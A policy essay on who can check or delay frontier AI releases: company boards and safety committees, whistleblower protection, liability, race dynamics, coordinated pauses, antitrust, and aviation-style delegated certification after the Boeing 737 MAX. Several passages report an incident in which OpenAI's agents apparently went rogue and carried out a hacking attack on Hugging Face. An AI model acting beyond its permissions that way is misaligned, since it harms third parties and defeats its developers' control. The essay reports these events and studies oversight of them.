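Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified in May 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the launch of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had at times been deceptive with her and others, though she had wanted him to stay in the job. Both testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who owns a rival company.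 Zilis works for another of his companies and is the mother of four of his children. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle how well it reviewed ChatGPT. If Zilis is right, the board had full legal authority over the company but no chance to use it before the launch.

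Anthropic has faced a different complaint, that it dropped a requirement before the requirement applied. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time any model needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had not kept the promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the abilities that would trigger the fourth level. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which were still missing. The episode shows that a company under commercial pressure can change its own promises as well as its tests, though it does not show that Anthropic changed the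 policy in order to sell the model.

California has made the most serious allegation. In a statement about the lawsuit he filed on 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed the Hugging Face attack on a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI replied that it takes misalignment seriously and that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta support the second point. But if several companies made the same mistake, they may all have faced the same incentives.

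### Boards that can delay a launch

A company can try to limit this conflict of interest by giving a veto to people who don't profit from the launch. In 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee with authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The committee became central to OpenAI's restructuring a year later, when the company's commercial arm, still controlled by a nonprofit, was turned into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments.

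The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires directors deciding on safety and security to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. In the worked example, directors who followed this rule would leave out the company's $1 billion and weigh the other $2 billion of benefits against the full loss, giving a bar of 2 per cent instead of 20. The committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's, though he may attend all of the corporation's board meetings. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same terms.

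The committee has delayed releases. *Who is Zico Kolter?*, in The Independent, reports that shortly after the agreements Kolter declined to say whether it had done so, citing confidentiality. In May 2026 he testified at the Musk trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee's requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted. His testimony is the best evidence that any check on developers has changed a release. It also weakens the objection of a critic, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

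Kolter's testimony doesn't show that the agreements with the attorneys general made a difference. He had described them as largely confirming powers the committee already held, and the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A delay could have been a two-day wait for a missing report or a month spent repairing a dangerous model.

The committee is also small for its task. It has four part-time members, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign of dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the corporation's board, though the agreements required a second by late October. OpenAI had not published its contract with the committee or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". The nonprofit must ignore profit, but its stake in OpenAI was worth nearly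 $200 billion, so it becomes richer when the company does well.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct power over releases. Its trustees hold no shares, and they choose their successors in consultation with the company, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. They can appoint and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and eventually a majority, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Replacing directors might change the company's behavior over several years, but it would be poorly suited to stopping an imminent launch. The Trust has no vote on ordinary releases, and there is no public example of it changing one.

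Anthropic, which plans to sell shares to the public, is also a public benefit corporation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* explains that this status requires managers to consider certain broader interests as well as profit. This rule is weaker than the one OpenAI accepted for safety decisions, because managers can consider those interests and still put profit first.

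### Employees who speak up

Employees can know how safe a system really is when executives and regulators do not. A law that protects them from retaliation makes it more likely that a bad safety estimate will be exposed. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to manage serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Before 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after they became public.

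The protection is better suited to reporting a clear breach, such as hiding a failed test, than a disagreement about the safety standard. If a tester thinks that a week of testing was too short, or that a 5 per cent risk is too high, the company may have broken no rule. The law also doesn't cover going to a newspaper, as the Financial Times' sources did in 2025.

No public case shows that a legally protected disclosure changed a release. Ordinary internal dissent has a better record, since OpenAI's own researchers raised concerns before the GPT-6.1 delay. Management was willing to listen in that case. Whistleblower laws are meant for cases where management won't listen, but the model may already be on sale by the time an investigator reads the complaint.

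### Liability and insurance instead of prior approval

Liability lets a developer release what it likes and makes it pay for the damage afterwards. Its advantage is that no official needs to understand the model in advance, because the developer has a financial reason to use what it knows. This works only if the penalty is about the right size, and California's suit against OpenAI suggests how far off it can be. Attorney General Rob Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a court counted each of the 80 incidents he cites as one violation, the total would be $200,000. Even if it counted each of the roughly 17,000 actions in the Hugging Face attack, the total would be $42.5 million. The suit also asks the court to order better monitoring and secure testing environments,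 which would probably affect OpenAI's conduct more than the penalties.

Private victims could claim larger sums, but they would have to prove what the model did and that the developer was legally responsible for it. A company also can't pay more than it owns. If a developer with $2 billion in assets caused the $100 billion loss in the example, it would go bankrupt after losing $2 billion, so its bar would be 50 per cent even under a law that made it fully liable. This matters less for Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026, than for a small company with a powerful model.

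There is no public evidence that fear of liability has changed a frontier release, but it may have. A company that held back a model on its lawyers' advice would have little reason to announce it. California's suit came more than two months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale.

Compulsory insurance would deal with the problem of limited assets. If the small developer had to insure against the whole $100 billion loss, a fair premium at a 3 per cent chance of failure would be $3 billion, so the developer would not release a product that earned it only $1 billion. The insurer would lose money if it underestimated the chance of failure, so it would have reason to inspect the model and demand changes before covering it. However, insuring the full loss would make the developer too cautious, as full liability does, because it would pay for all the harm but receive only a third of the benefit.

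Insurers also usually set prices from past claims, and a new model has none. Car accidents mostly happen independently, so the premiums of many safe drivers pay for a few crashes, but copies of one AI model share the same flaws and could fail for thousands of customers in the same week. An insurer would therefore probably cap its cover well below $100 billion, and the premium would reflect only the capped amount. No insurer is publicly known to have changed the release of a frontier model by refusing cover or by what it charged for cover.

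## Does the least cautious developer set the bar for everyone?

A developer that pays for only part of the damage it causes has reason to release too early even without rivals. Rivals can make matters worse in two ways. In a race, developers knowingly take more risk because a careful company may lose to a faster one. In what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, every developer means well, but the one that most underestimates the danger releases its model and everyone else bears the consequences. Making it less profitable to be first would slow a race, but would not stop a company that believes its dangerous model is safe.

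### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level, c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

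Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to that team, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI works. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, dropping precautions rarely makes up for a gap in skill.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Its average payoff is s if it wins and s(1 − e) if an equally safe rival wins, so winning is worth an extra se and the cut raises its expected payoff by εse/µ. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/n, because the team already had a 1/n chance of winning and its AI is now more likely to fail. The two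 effects balance at s = µ/(en), and teams choose total safety if that figure is 1 or more. With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and five teams choose one fifth.

If each team knows only its own skill, weak teams gamble more than strong ones. If all teams know one another's skill, what matters is the gap, Δ, between the best two. The runner-up can win only by accepting a safety level at least Δ below the leader's, which is worthwhile only if the leader's safety is above Δ/e. The leader therefore settles at Δ/e, or at total safety if its lead is big enough. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

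| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own skill | Teams know everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in every column. The risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. They also found that adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. With the importance of skill (µ) at 4 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five.

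When everyone's skill is public, the leader's safety bar depends on how close its nearest rival is, and that rival need not be the least cautious developer. The leader can choose total safety without being overtaken only if it is far enough ahead.

The model assumes a race with one finish line, one winner and teams that know exactly how much risk they are taking. Real developers release AI models every few months, share a market and lose customers when products fail. In the forum discussion *ai arms race*, commenters suggested that a product needs some safety to work, and that the model should include a government regulator. Both changes could make cutting corners less rewarding. The percentages help show the direction of each factor's effect, but they are not forecasts.

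### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five developers could each release a model with the same dangerous ability, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases the model is 41 per cent. With N developers and an error rate of p, the chance of release is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which approaches certainty as N grows.

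Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that the least cautious person can set the bar for everyone even without greed or bias. In their model, everyone acts for the common good, and each person's estimate of an action's value is as likely to be too high as too low. The average estimate would be a good guide, but the highest one determines whether anyone acts. If the action's true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error in these estimates, there is about a 50% chance that at least one person in a group of four will go ahead. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a few rabbits to Australia in 1859, believing they could do little harm.

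A decision-maker who knows about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it without coordinating with others, by asking how good the action would look if everyone else had judged it bad. In a version of the model where the action's true value and the errors in estimating it vary equally, a lone decision-maker should act whenever its estimate is above zero, but each of four decision-makers should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

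They could also share their evidence or take a vote. If the five developers followed a majority, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the 41 per cent risk would fall below 1 per cent. If each had a veto instead, and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, they would block a safe model 41 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act leaves out the people affected and anyone who thought the project unwise and so never acquired the ability. A vote among frontier developers would leave out both groups.

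The 41 per cent figure is correct only if developers' errors are independent, but developers use similar training methods and tests. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance of at least one release would drop to 10 per cent. But the chance that all five release would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 10 per cent, and no developer would be left to warn of the danger. The calculation also treats every release as equally risky, although one company may put much better safeguards around an ability than another.

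Another objection is that, historically, people who acted against the majority view have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. But they suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra boldness helped. Neither point is easy to test. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on their concession. The objection is weakest for actions that nobody can undo, because people can end a mistaken delay at any time.

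### Can caution spread?

In the race model, safety only slows a team down. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that buyers reject unsafe products. If he is right, precautions also win customers, and the careless company could lose the race. This is plausible for harms that customers suffer themselves, such as an AI agent deleting their files, but less so for attacks on outsiders, because a customer who benefits from a powerful model may tolerate a risk that falls mostly on strangers.

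Anthropic's strategy depends on a related idea, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the "Race to the Top". A leading company shows that careful practices are affordable, publishes its methods and attracts staff who want to work that way. Amodei writes that when a safety practice leads new recruits to choose Anthropic, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

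That is his account of his own company, but there is public evidence that rivals sometimes follow. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that when Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access, Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a product, so this doesn't show that rivals would copy a more demanding form of caution.

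Amodei accepts that the strategy involves a tension, because a company that leads the field can do more to pull others towards better practices but also speeds the field up. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to build more powerful AI as well as to copy its precautions, which is a bad trade if those precautions are still inadequate. He adds that Amodei himself admits the strategy also works to some extent from second place. How good the trade is depends on how much Anthropic has sped up the field, which nobody can measure without knowing what the other companies would have done in its absence.

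### Promises that depend on rivals

In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to stay below their own risk thresholds, and the promise did not depend on what their rivals did. Anthropic had similarly pledged in its policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

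This condition closely matches the race model, in which a leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. A serious argument for it is that if a developer with no lead pauses, customers may move to a less careful company, and the same abilities reach the public with weaker safeguards. However, if every developer adopted the condition, none would have to pause when several were level, which is when danger is greatest in the model. A lead is also hard to prove. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, and a company that wants to continue can usually find some test on which a rival is close behind.

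A developer could reserve the right to lower its safeguards once a rival has released a comparable model. Suppose three developers with such clauses will accept a 1, 2 and 5 per cent chance of serious failure respectively. After the third releases its model, the other two may reason that one more model with a 5 per cent risk changes little, and release their own at that level. The least cautious developer would then have set the bar for all three, although the other two consider a 5 per cent risk unacceptable.

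At Anthropic, an argument that relies on a rival's conduct is harder to use because the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both accept it. Even a strict board would not restore the old pledge, because a separate condition about a lead determines when Anthropic must stop.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers slowed down in 2026, which suggests that competition leaves them more room to do so than a strict race would. OpenAI halted some training for two weeks in the summer and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's parameters better and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.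 The company is also trying out a 14-day wait before using any new frontier-advancing model to make later models more capable, though safety and security research can start immediately.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. By the same article's count, Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Anthropic was therefore giving up time while a close rival kept releasing models, which a company following its least cautious competitor would not do.

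The restraint had limits. Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models after September, saying they meant to slow down, not stop, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the month it had planned to start training their successor. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

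The race model also predicts that a leader will spend part of its lead on safety, so a pause by a company that is behind would be stronger evidence against the model. OpenAI's pauses may be an example, since Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged in September that Anthropic was winning the race. But OpenAI had just lost control of its own agents and was under intense public scrutiny, so its pauses are weak evidence of what a trailing company would do without those pressures.

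In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers admit embedded evaluators, that those in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a wider agreement. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for alignment work without losing their commercial advantage. The race model supports this argument, because if every team raises its safety by the same amount, their scores stay in the same order and the chance of disaster falls.

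Each team could still gain by secretly cutting its safety again, so an agreement needs a way to detect cheating. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares the problem with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering everyday questions. The article also describes a newer two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one possible outcome of that model, both sides would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will not. Embedded evaluators are meant to reduce that fear.

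By November, Amodei had concluded that voluntary measures were not enough, because a single company that refused them could endanger the public. He asked for a law that would bind every frontier developer, with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successor. By his reasoning, careful developers can keep their own standards high whatever others do, but this does not protect the public from a model that a careless developer releases.

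Critics suspect Amodei's motives. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that a company's self-imposed constraint becomes an advantage only when the state extends it to competitors. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but disputes that the industry should set the pace. If Il Foglio is right, Anthropic has a reason to want a law that binds its competitors, but the law could still be a good one. How much it would protect Anthropic depends largely on which companies it covers, and Amodei would exempt smaller ones.

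### Open-weight releases

The least cautious developer has the most influence when it releases an open-weight model. Nobody can recall the copies, and anyone can retrain them to remove the safeguards, so one developer's decision is final for everybody. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is milder for actions people can undo, which excludes open-weight releases.

An open release can also make it much easier for other developers to argue that one more model adds little risk. If a dangerous ability is already free to download, withholding an equally capable closed model protects few people. But this argument applies only to abilities the open model has, so it doesn't justify releasing something more dangerous.

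Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. If open models stay that close behind, a closed developer that withholds a dangerous ability delays its spread by some months but does not prevent it. That delay can still give people time to repair software, which is why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview.

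Limits on open releases would also help companies that sell closed models. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to Anthropic and OpenAI, and predicts that heavy regulation would crush new companies. Limits on open releases could therefore both reduce the risk from irreversible releases and protect established companies' profits.

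### Competition law

Any developer may slow down on its own, but an agreement among several to do so may raise legal problems. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by a law firm, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output. Courts condemn the clearest agreements of this kind without examining their effects, and the firm doubts that any safety justification would then help. If the restriction were part of a legitimate collaboration, a court would instead weigh its benefits against its harm to competition. The companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together but each set its own timetable.

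Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to cover certain conversations about safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce competition law, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an exemption together. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, and that the administration dismissed it as "moat-digging".

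By 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google faced a lawsuit alleging that they had illegally coordinated a slowdown, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). In Europe, Loupia points to the case against carmakers that colluded over emissions technology. Although the carmakers held back technology that would have protected the public, while the AI companies would be holding back technology that might endanger it, both cases involve competitors agreeing to limit how fast they improve their products.

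Some lawyers think the companies exaggerate the antitrust obstacle. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Other experts cite an earlier statement by the American authorities that competitors may share information about cybersecurity threats. Such sharing would help most with the unilateralist's curse, because a developer that had missed a danger could learn of it from the others. It would help much less in a race, where developers already know the danger and need assurance that their rivals will wait too. An agreement to wait is also the kind most likely to break the law.

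A statute could give that assurance, because companies that obey the same legal waiting period have not made an agreement with one another. American legislation has largely stalled, but Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. They could push a bill through even if the White House is unenthusiastic, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

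## What happened when aircraft and medical device makers certified their own products?

A law that binds every frontier developer must also specify who checks that each model complies. Aircraft and medical device regulators have long left much of the checking of products to manufacturers, or to private firms that manufacturers pay. Amodei has proposed an aviation-style system for AI.

Under self-certification, a maker declares that its product meets the required standard and can then sell it. European makers of bandages and other low-risk medical devices do this. Under delegated certification, a regulator lets the maker's staff or a private body certify products on its behalf, but can check their work or withdraw their authority. AI developers that release models under their own safety frameworks are closer to self-certification, but unlike the device makers, they also write the standard.

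### What the FAA keeps and what it hands over

Nobody may sell a new American-made aircraft for use in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified it. The agency may delegate parts of this work to "a qualified private person", as the FAA's *Delegated Organizations* explains. The present programme dates from the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), a rule that widened the tasks companies could take on and let more companies apply. An Organization Designation Authorization, or ODA, allows a manufacturer to form a unit of its own employees who act for the FAA while the manufacturer pays their salaries. A law firm's guide, Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization*, describes how such a unit handles a new design. Together with the reviews of the Boeing case, it gives roughly this sequence:

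1. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which approves a design, and the FAA establishes which regulations the design must meet.
2. The manufacturer writes plans for showing that it complies. The FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to leave to the unit.
3. The manufacturer's engineers design and test the aircraft, and members of the unit judge whether the results satisfy the regulations.
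4. The unit sends its data to the FAA, which reviews the work and issues the type certificate if it agrees.
5. Once production starts, the unit can check that each finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

The FAA has strong powers over these units on paper. Under the eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005), as it stood in July 2026, a unit may perform only the functions listed in an FAA-approved manual. It may not issue an approval until the FAA has made any findings the agency reserved for itself. The company must keep other duties and "other interference" from affecting the unit's work. The FAA can inspect the company at any time and suspend or end the authorization for any reason.

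Regulators delegate certification because they have too few staff and because manufacturers know their own products better. Aviation authorities around the world do it, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years, relying on it more as aircraft became more complex. Supervising one company also takes less effort than supervising hundreds of individuals, which *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), from the aviation trade association NATA, quotes as the FAA's reason for moving further towards delegating to organisations. The same arguments apply to AI developers.

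### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under heavy pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. The aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

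In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, counted certification plans rather than tasks and found that the FAA delegated acceptance of about 40 per cent of them at first and more later. The FAA initially kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS, the plane's automated flight control software, but later delegated that to Boeing too.

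The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 people, including 24 engineers, while Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 people. The 24 engineers had to audit Boeing's unit, make the findings the FAA hadn't delegated to it, and cover five families of aircraft. The panel wasn't sure how many of these engineers were beginners.

Boeing did not tell the FAA several things that would have drawn attention to MCAS. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Four members of Boeing's unit knew about this, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that any of them had told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training, and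 a member of the unit agreed with the plan. In 2016 another member asked how pilots would cope with repeated activation and faulty sensor data, but raised the question only inside the company.

In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the aircraft at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. Some FAA staff may have heard briefings on MCAS, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found the description of the system scattered across several documents, some of which Boeing had not updated. The FAA also received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, which left out the underlying assumptions and arrived too late to influence the design.

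Boeing's unit members may not have broken any rule by staying silent. ODA holders must report unsafe conditions in products they have already approved, but the House investigators found no general requirement for unit members to pass on what they learned during design. Without such a requirement, delegated certifiers are little help with problems the regulator doesn't know to ask about.

The FAA's guidance was also poor. For test flights, it often assumed that a pilot would take one second to recognise a fault and three more to respond. Boeing used those four seconds as a design assumption. MCAS moved the aircraft's horizontal tail surface by 0.27 degrees a second, so the surface would move a little over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing considered manageable. If the pilot took 10 seconds, it would move more than twice as far. The panel found no studies that supported the FAA's figures,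 and cited research in which airline pilots took much longer. If the FAA's own engineers had applied the same guidance, they might have approved the same design.

In Boeing's November 2016 survey of its unit, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure" and 29 per cent said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. The people under the most pressure may have been more eager to reply or more afraid to, so these figures may not represent the whole unit. The panel independently found signs of pressure. It also found that Boeing's procedures required unit members to try to settle a question inside the company before involving FAA experts.

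The panel believed that closer FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. But some of the failures had nothing to do with delegation. FAA managers overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing on the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection, which a regulator could do even if it delegated nothing. Democratic staff wrote the House report. They investigated only Boeing's unit, so their findings can't show whether other manufacturers' units had the same problems.

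### Reform, and Boeing's powers since

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after several other authorities had done so, and let it fly again in November 2020. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers of large airliners must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the aircraft without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the people manufacturers choose to do certification work on its behalf, and a manager who interferes with one of them can face a civil penalty. Before the FAA delegates a finding on a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

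Congress also ordered an outside review of Boeing. The FAA appointed the reviewers in January 2023 and they reported on 26 February 2024, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*. They found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made retaliation less likely but still possible. In May 2024 Congress set a deadline for unit members to complete ethics training, according to legal notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. The FAA revised its instructions for ODAs in 2025. PolicyRisk's *FAA Refines Aircraft Safety Approval Handbook* reports that they now explicitly allow unit members to contact the FAA directly, which Boeing's procedures had obstructed.

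Boeing kept its ODA but lost some of the powers that came with it. The FAA stopped letting it issue airworthiness certificates, which clear individual aircraft to fly, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts needed to hold the panel in place. The FAA then capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month.

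The FAA began to return those powers in 2025. It renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from June. From 29 September it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA issued them in the other weeks, so it could keep inspecting finished aircraft itself and compare its findings with Boeing's. Earlier that month, the FAA had proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly because a Boeing employee had allegedly pressed a member of its ODA unit to approve a 737 MAX that the member had found did not comply. Congress had prohibited such pressure about three years before the alleged incident, which gave the FAA grounds to act, but Boeing's delivery schedule still gave employees a reason to apply it.

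### Aviation's safety record under delegation

The best argument for delegation is that flying became much safer while regulators relied on it. American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, a period with between 10.5 and 11 million commercial flights a year in the United States. Over the 20 years to 2018, deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95 per cent. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that with adequate FAA oversight, even extensive delegation "does not in itself compromise safety".

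This record shows that delegation is compatible with a very high level of safety, but not that delegation caused it. Pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation also improved over the same years. The American figures exclude both 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad. Most of the aircraft then flying were also designed before the 2005 programme, so the record is better evidence for earlier forms of delegation than for the version Boeing used.

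Aircraft makers can also estimate rare failures in a way that AI developers cannot. The panel put the worldwide rate at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Under the 3/n rule for clean test records, a manufacturer would need 7.5 to 9 million flights without a fatal crash to show by testing alone that a new aircraft was that safe. Nobody flies that many tests, so engineers instead estimate how often each part fails and add backups. If two sensors fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. MCAS lacked this protection because it acted on one sensor.

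An AI developer can't easily make the same calculation. It has no table of failure rates for the parts of a neural network, and a second copy of a model is a poor backup because it shares the first copy's flaws. An official who lets the developer's staff approve an AI model would be trusting them with a much less settled kind of judgement.

### How the United States approves medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) delegates much less. For the riskiest devices, such as replacement heart valves, a maker needs premarket approval. The maker submits laboratory results, manufacturing details and usually clinical trial data, and the FDA decides whether the evidence gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

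Most moderate-risk devices take a shorter route called 510(k), after a section of the law. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Both must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions or make the new device less safe or effective. The US Supreme Court noted in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 hours for premarket approval.

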